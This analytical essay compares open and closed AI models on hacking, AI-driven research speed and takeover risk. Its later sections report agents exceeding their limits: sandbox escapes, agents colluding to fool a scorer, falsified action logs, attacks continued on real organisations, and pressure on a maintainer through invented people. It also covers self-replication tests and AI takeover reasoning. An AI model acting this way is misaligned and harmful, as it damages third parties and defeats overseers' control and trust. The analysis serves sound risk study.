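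The seven-month estimate comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from its tasks because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. In the same network, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

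The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts models and tasks on a common scale, where 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model's ability is *A* and a task's difficulty is *D*, the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*)/400))

A model 400 points above a task's difficulty succeeds about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which again gives a lag of four months. Across all subjects, it was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

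UK AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jump closed models made in April 2026. Evidence on this came over the next two months.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, because of its hacking ability, gave it only to selected defenders. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen hacking tests and, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's site, forecast that equally capable models would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

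At first, open models seemed far behind closed ones. One of the best measures is ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It asks a model to build exploits, or working attacks, for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. All 41 have since been repaired. The hardest goal is to make the browser run any code the attacker chooses. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open model UK AISI and CAISI had tested, achieved it for none.

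Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after Kimi K3 came out. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also describes two weeks of evaluation with selected security partners before publication, so the weights would be released around 28 August.

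Mythos existed before its announcement. On 7 April Anthropic described what its testers had found "over the past month", so they must have had the model by about 7 March, perhaps earlier.

| Starting point | To Z.AI's announcement | To the published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing, about 7 March | 160 days (5.3 months) | 174 days (5.7 months) |
| Anthropic's announcement, 7 April | 129 days (4.2 months) | 143 days (4.7 months) |

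The last column matters most to defenders because attackers could not run GLM-5.3 in private until they had the weights. Z.AI's delay accounted for two weeks of the time before then. The delay did little for the safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues could bypass them between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

These intervals measure how long open developers took to match Mythos only if GLM-5.3 did match it. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran both models on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points, too large to tell the two models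 apart on this test. On Anthropic's internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 succeeded at any of them.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and could gain if governments restricted open Chinese models, so its warnings need independent support. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking so far and estimated that the model was around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

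Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.AI's claim, but a comparison with GLM-5.2 doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scored on Epoch AI's hacking index where the best closed models had stood six or seven months earlier. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. So on this index GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up with Mythos when it came out, even though it nearly equalled Mythos on ExploitBench.

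Even a partial match came sooner than expected. On the trend from before Mythos, closed models would have reached its level around November 2026. Cheng and colleagues also forecast late November at the earliest, but Z.AI published its weights 98 days after that forecast.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training rather than a new pretraining run. Part of the post-training was hacking practice in controlled environments, and the model card says this ability developed faster than the company had expected. Outsiders who watched only for large new training runs would have had no warning.

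### Why the estimates differ

The table brings together the main measurements. They cover different models and periods, so they don't form a single trend.

| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Average to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
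| UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Easy tests hide differences between good models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos scored 92.9%. On one mathematics test GLM-5.2 scored higher, with 97.8% to Mythos's 95%. But on CAISI's private software test GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos 80.1%, and on ExploitBench they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. Judging by the science and mathematics scores alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that GLM-5.2 had already caught up.

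The same problem affects hacking tests. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had already suspected that CyberGym was close to its practical maximum, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague. A small lead on it is therefore weak evidence that one model is the better hacker. A good score on a difficult test is more informative. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on an independent test of large software projects.

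Open models struggle more with long attacks than with separate tasks. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.3 did not close this gap. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. An attacker who can already plan an operation and only needs help with an exploit may therefore benefit from open models earlier than someone who wants the model to do everything.

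Averages can also hide occasional successes. Kimi K3 stopped about halfway through "The Last Ones" on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. If its true chance of success is one in ten and the runs are independent, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker.

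Researchers also have to decide how to count a success. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos achieved the hardest goal on ExploitBench for 21 of 41 flaws (51%), counting a flaw if any of several trials succeeded. The later figure of 56 successes in 410 attempts (14%) counts every attempt separately. Comparing one model's best result with another's average would give a badly misleading lag.

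Finally, estimates of the lag depend on which dates and model versions are compared. Some early comparisons found Mythos close to GPT-5.5 because they used an early internal version of Mythos, not the stronger one that Anthropic gave to defenders in April. Release dates also leave out the time a developer uses a model privately, which for Mythos was about a month or more.

### From a lag in hacking to a lag in AGI

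AISI states that its results apply only to hacking, and the lag does vary by ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind at hacking but six months behind overall. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Hacking ability may also be unusually easy to copy. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise on thousands of flaws and reward each success. Business strategies and scientific judgements take longer to check. If AGI depends on skills that are slow to check, or on a much larger pretraining run, Z.AI's two months of post-training are a poor guide to how fast an open developer could reproduce it.

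Suppose that AGI requires several abilities, and that closed models acquire ability *i* on date *cᵢ* and open models acquire it *lᵢ* months later. The first closed AGI arrives when closed models have the last ability, and the first open AGI when open models have theirs:

lag in AGI = max(*cᵢ* + *lᵢ*) − max(*cᵢ*)

The lag between the first closed AGI and the first open one can't be shorter than the lag for whichever ability closed models acquire last. Suppose closed models master hacking in January and long-term memory in December, and open models take five months to copy the hacking but nine to copy the memory. The first open AGI arrives nine months after the first closed one, and the five-month lag in hacking makes no difference. Closed models are already strong hackers, so hacking is unlikely to be the last ability they need.

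Two cases suggest that open developers can reproduce even an unexpected advance quickly. R1 matched o1-preview's new way of reasoning in just over four months, and GLM-5.3 approached Mythos's hacking ability in just under five. However, these cases are among the best known partly because the followers were fast.

These lags apply only if somebody publishes the model. Z.AI waited two weeks to release GLM-5.3 because of what it could do, and a company that had trained an AGI might wait much longer or keep it private. Attackers who only need a model that is good at hacking won't have to wait for an open AGI, since the lag in hacking has already been as short as four or five months.

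## Whether AI-driven research lengthens or shortens the lead

Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months, but people were still directing most AI research then. If AI takes over much of that research, the leaders may extend their lead, because they have the best models and the most chips. But if their discoveries spread, followers may catch up sooner than they do now.

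### Months and capability

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the doubling time for the best models at four to seven months. If it is four months, the leader's horizon is longer than that of a follower six months behind by a factor of

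2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

For example, the leader might manage 28-hour tasks and the follower ten-hour tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, the leader's tasks would be 1.8 times as long as the follower's, rather than 2.8 times.

If the leader's research speeds up fivefold and the follower's doesn't, the leader makes as much progress in six months as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. With a doubling every four months, that would multiply its horizon by 2^(30/4), or about 180. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold for so long, so this isn't a forecast, but a six-month lead can be a small advantage or an enormous one.

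The usual measure of the lag would not show such a change at first. For six months after the speed-up, the follower passes through levels that the leader reached at the old pace, so the measured lag stays at six months. At the end of those six months, the follower would need another 30 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level.

The effect on defenders depends on when each developer reaches a particular dangerous ability. Suppose the leader would reach it in 12 months at the old pace, and the follower in 18.

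| Change in research speed | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Only the leader, twofold | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Only the leader, fivefold | Month 2.4 | Month 18 | 15.6 months |
| Both at once, fivefold | Month 2.4 | Month 3.6 | 1.2 months |
| Both fivefold, the follower six months later | Month 2.4 | Month 8.4 | 6 months |

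If only the leader speeds up, defenders get more warning but the same deadline. If both speed up at the same time, defenders get about five weeks. The last row applies if a developer's speed depends on how good its own models are, in which case the follower goes through the same burst of progress six months after the leader. The lag then stays at six months, but the leader's models are much further ahead during the burst.

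### Why more researchers may need more chips

To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher has to train a model with it and compare the results. If a company adds a million AI researchers to its thousand human ones, it will have many more ideas but no more chips to test them on. The AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop the failures early. According to the compute bottleneck argument, these measures can't make up for a shortage of chips for long, so extra researchers soon achieve very little.

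Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A simple version of their formula is

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the labour of people and AI. Start with *K* = *L* = 1, which makes *F* = 1, then increase the labour a hundredfold without adding chips. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.98-fold, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

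Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute can easily replace each other. But leading models also grew, which made it more expensive to test an idea at nearly full size. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many such tests a company could afford, rather than its raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

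The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. The data can't settle it, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That may be far too low, since other researchers estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used for experiments. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

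Chips could also limit progress in another way, since many past improvements in algorithms paid off mainly in large training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving *A* further has no effect until the developer gets more compute. They add that developers who could keep buying chips had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find such algorithms.

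### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Better AI improves the algorithms, which in turn make the next AI better. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort;
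- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using a scale based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The second must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

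The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

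Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the reported gain. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold because companies use so much AI, and that would raise the threshold again. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

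A speed-up could also be temporary. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive stages, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage became free, training would still cost half as much as before. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the apples within easy reach and leave the rest to people.

METR tested this on a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and each further 1% gain in speed cost them about $2,500 in working time. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. They found some cheap gains, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, though newer models may get further.

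Tadepalli describes two ways better AI helps research. More capable AI can do a larger share of the work, and more efficient AI does the same work with less compute, so a company can run more copies. Neither can replace the other, just as no number of first-year students would equal one outstanding researcher, who still couldn't do everything alone. For research to keep accelerating, each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the amount of research that the remaining human-only tasks would allow. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour and 3.45 for the limit set by human-only tasks, so efficiency barely meets the requirement.

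AI research accelerates in this way in 49% of simulations that allow for the uncertainty. It does so in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves fastest, and in none of the fifth where it improves slowest. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so 49% is too high if companies run short of chips for experiments or training.

### Who gains if chips or ideas are scarce

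If chips limit progress, the owners of the largest clusters should extend their lead. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can run a tenth of the experiments, and AI researchers can't make up for the missing compute. The leader also earns more from its better models and can spend the money on more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. A Chinese company under export controls would struggle to match that growth, even if it had the money.

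This lead would still do little to keep a particular ability from spreading, because followers don't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. A chip shortage could even help followers later, if it pushed leaders to look for methods that work in small training runs, which developers with little money can use.

If ideas limit progress instead, AIs doing research could find many ways to train models more cheaply, and followers could use any that leaked. Followers could also use open models as researchers, although these are some months behind the leader's models.

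However, a world where ideas are scarce favours followers only if the ideas spread. The leader can run many more AI researchers than anyone else, so it would probably make most of the discoveries. If it kept them secret, it could pull away even faster than in a world where chips are scarce, because it wouldn't have to wait for new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could then become large differences in power.

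When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive, so his statement doesn't prove that rivals could have used them. But it suggests that at least some of the speed-up comes from methods that others could copy without buying as many chips.

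### Speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's own estimate of how much of its research Claude directs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, says that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Merging eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast, particularly if the code has to wait for chips to run on.

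OpenAI's figures mainly measure how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from about $50 in April to $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. OpenAI evidently thinks this help is worth paying for, but neither figure measures how much AI speeds up its research.

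The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, so the assessment isn't purely self-reported, though the data came from Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

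METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

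Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these informal polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, research might go only twice as fast. For example, if staff work takes up 55% of a project and becomes 12 times as fast, while the other 45% is waiting for training runs, the project takes about half as long.

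Even a twofold speed-up surprised some specialists. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year. Todd thought in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Some of the earlier progress came from reasoning models rather than AI-driven research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models.

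It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has sped up more than its followers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The gap may mean that Anthropic has moved ahead, but METR also suggests that the company's earlier scores may be too low or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

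The lag in hacking ability offers a rough check. Suppose a follower was six months behind in October 2025, and only the leader then doubled its speed. By August 2026 the lag would have grown to eight months. Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.3, released that month, ranged from four to seven months. This suggests that open developers had sped up too, perhaps because they used AI in their own research or trained on the leaders' outputs. However, hacking may be easier to copy than other abilities, and the estimates cover only models that outsiders could test.

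Anthropic had better models that outsiders couldn't test. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Zvi notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, so lags measured from release dates may miss much of it.

### How pauses affect the lead

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused work on its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed training and internal use of these models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training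 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

If a leader is six months ahead and its follower works at the same speed, an 11-day pause reduces the lead by about 6%. Estimates of the lag are too rough to detect a change that small. A company loses more progress in a pause if AI has sped up its research. If OpenAI had been working at twice its old pace, it lost what would once have been 22 days of progress. The pause also gave OpenAI and others some protection. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, which has since been updated.

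If the leader pauses before either developer has a dangerous ability, it reaches that ability 11 days later, but the pause doesn't change when an independent follower reaches it. Defenders therefore lose 11 days of warning. A follower that relies on distilling the leader's models may also be delayed, in which case both developers get the ability later and defenders lose less warning or none.

When only one leading company pauses, the gap between the best model and its followers may not change. Anthropic finished training two of its unreleased models between August and October, around the time of OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI may therefore have lost more ground to Anthropic than the leaders as a group lost to open developers.

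In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A company that has already accelerated loses less of its lead by slowing down than by stopping. If it works at twice its followers' pace, it can halve its speed and still keep the same lead in capability. It has less room to slow down if its followers have accelerated too, as the figures for GLM-5.3 suggest.

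Delaying a release lengthens a company's lead, whereas pausing training shortens it. During the delay, the company continues its research while followers can't distil the new model or learn from its abilities. A company that wants to be careful without losing its lead will therefore prefer to delay releases. But this doesn't protect against a model that escapes during training, which is why OpenAI paused in September.

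## Whether a hostile system needs a hostile owner

OpenAI paused its training in September because of what its own research model had done, with no thief or terrorist involved. An AGI might likewise act against people without anyone telling it to. If the first AGI does so, there will be no interval between the first AGI and the first malicious one.

### The conditions for an interval of zero

For an AGI to harm people without a hostile owner, it must have aims that lead it to do so, the ability to act on them, and hardware to run on while it acts.

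Harmful aims could arise by accident, because developers don't write a model's aims into it line by line. Reinforcement learning can reward cheating that developers don't notice, and the model may then keep pursuing high scores instead of what they wanted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step of the argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Resources, continued existence and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim, so even an AI whose only aim is to pass tests could have a reason to take over computers and stop people from switching it off. The argument is strongest for an AI that pursues the same aim for months, because one that drops its aim at the end of each task would gain little from power that takes a long time to build.

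Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. The evidence leaned slightly against models being aware of their own situation. None of the studies gave strong grounds to expect its results to hold in real use. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026.

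The chance of an interval of zero is the product of three chances:

P(harmful aims) × P(able to act, given such aims) × P(hardware, given both)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% gives a risk of 9%. If the last figure, the chance of having hardware, were only 10%, the risk would be 1%. Scarce compute could therefore reduce the risk a great deal, but only if the AI has to find its own hardware.

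### Inside the developer's data centre and outside it

An AGI in its developer's data centre already has hardware. If agents secretly used 0.1% of the capacity of the developer in the earlier comparison, they could run 109 copies of a model the size of GLM-5.2, more than the hostile group's 100 rented copies. A shortage of processors gives some protection, because staff waiting for processors have a reason to ask who is using them. The developer can also switch the machines off. Neither safeguard helps much if AI agents allocate the processors and write the usage reports.

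METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the AI agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made it robust against serious efforts to find and remove it, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could redact non-public information or withdraw without a public announcement, so the report may leave out some unflattering evidence.

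To run outside the data centre, the AI would have to copy its weights out, find computers that can hold them and keep the copies running. AISI's RepliBench tests the separate skills this requires, such as buying computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, AISI reports.

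AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. Its test tasks are simplified, and models did better at obtaining money and compute than at installing a copy and keeping it running. A model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but AISI doesn't claim that passing them all shows a model could complete the whole process. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute also had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

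If a system must complete four stages to copy itself, and it succeeds at each one 60% of the time, independently, the whole sequence succeeds about 13% of the time. A copy that made five attempts before somebody shut it down would leave 0.65 new copies on average, and the spread would die out. With ten attempts it would leave 1.3, and the number of copies would grow.

Scarce hardware lowers this number, because few of the computers an AI could break into can run a model as large as Kimi K3. There would be no such shortage if Byrnes is right that an AGI could run on a gaming PC.

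More recent work has tested the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, reports what its researchers believe is the first case of a model breaking into another computer and setting up a working copy of itself, which then did the same elsewhere. For the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the task was to copy an open model's weights. Those tests therefore don't show that a closed model could obtain its own weights, which its developer has much more reason to guard.

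### Whether an AI that needs people would wait

Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. An essay from AI Impacts argues in reply that such an attack would probably doom the AI too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires specialised companies in several countries, whose engineers learn much of their craft from one another.

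The AI could learn to do all this itself, but it would have to practise before it could be sure of surviving. The essay argues that people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its aims. Persuading or forcing the experts to help would also be hard, because there are many of them, spread across many places.

A reader objected that the essay overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't look for solutions from the AI's side. One possible solution is to keep running on existing chips. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of the remaining chips failed every five years, about 20,000 would still work after 50 years. Keeping the electricity on for that long might be harder than replacing the chips.

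Dependence on people gives an AI a reason not to kill nearly everyone, but it could still cause a great deal of harm, or seize power, while leaving the factories staffed. The essay also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. It concedes that an AI without them might not care about its own survival, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

Waiting is also risky, because developers replace their models often. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it acts now and a 60% chance if it is still in use in three years and acts then. If it has only a 5% chance of still being in use, waiting gives it a 3% chance of success, which is worse than acting now. It has less reason to act now if it expects its successors to share its aims, since they could act later. An AI might also attack too early because it misjudged its chances.

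If a hostile AGI waited before acting, the interval would be longer, but defenders might gain nothing, because the AGI would have a strong reason to hide the danger from them.

### Unauthorised attacks in 2026

The largest known case of AI agents exceeding their limits is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated with each other, although they were supposed to work in isolation, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack, although in the reasoning METR examined, agents recognised that it went beyond their tasks.

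METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for answers to the test.

The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and one coordinated the work of hundreds. They also tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The investigators looked almost entirely at one week of activity and relied heavily on often unreliable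 AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

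The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found a higher rate in a smaller set of runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

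AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so the 21% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In all three cases, the agents were working on hacking tasks that people had given them. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", a good name for a system that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. A system with lasting hostility would keep its harmful aims from one task to the next and act on them even when doing so didn't help with the task. None of the investigators reported such behavior.

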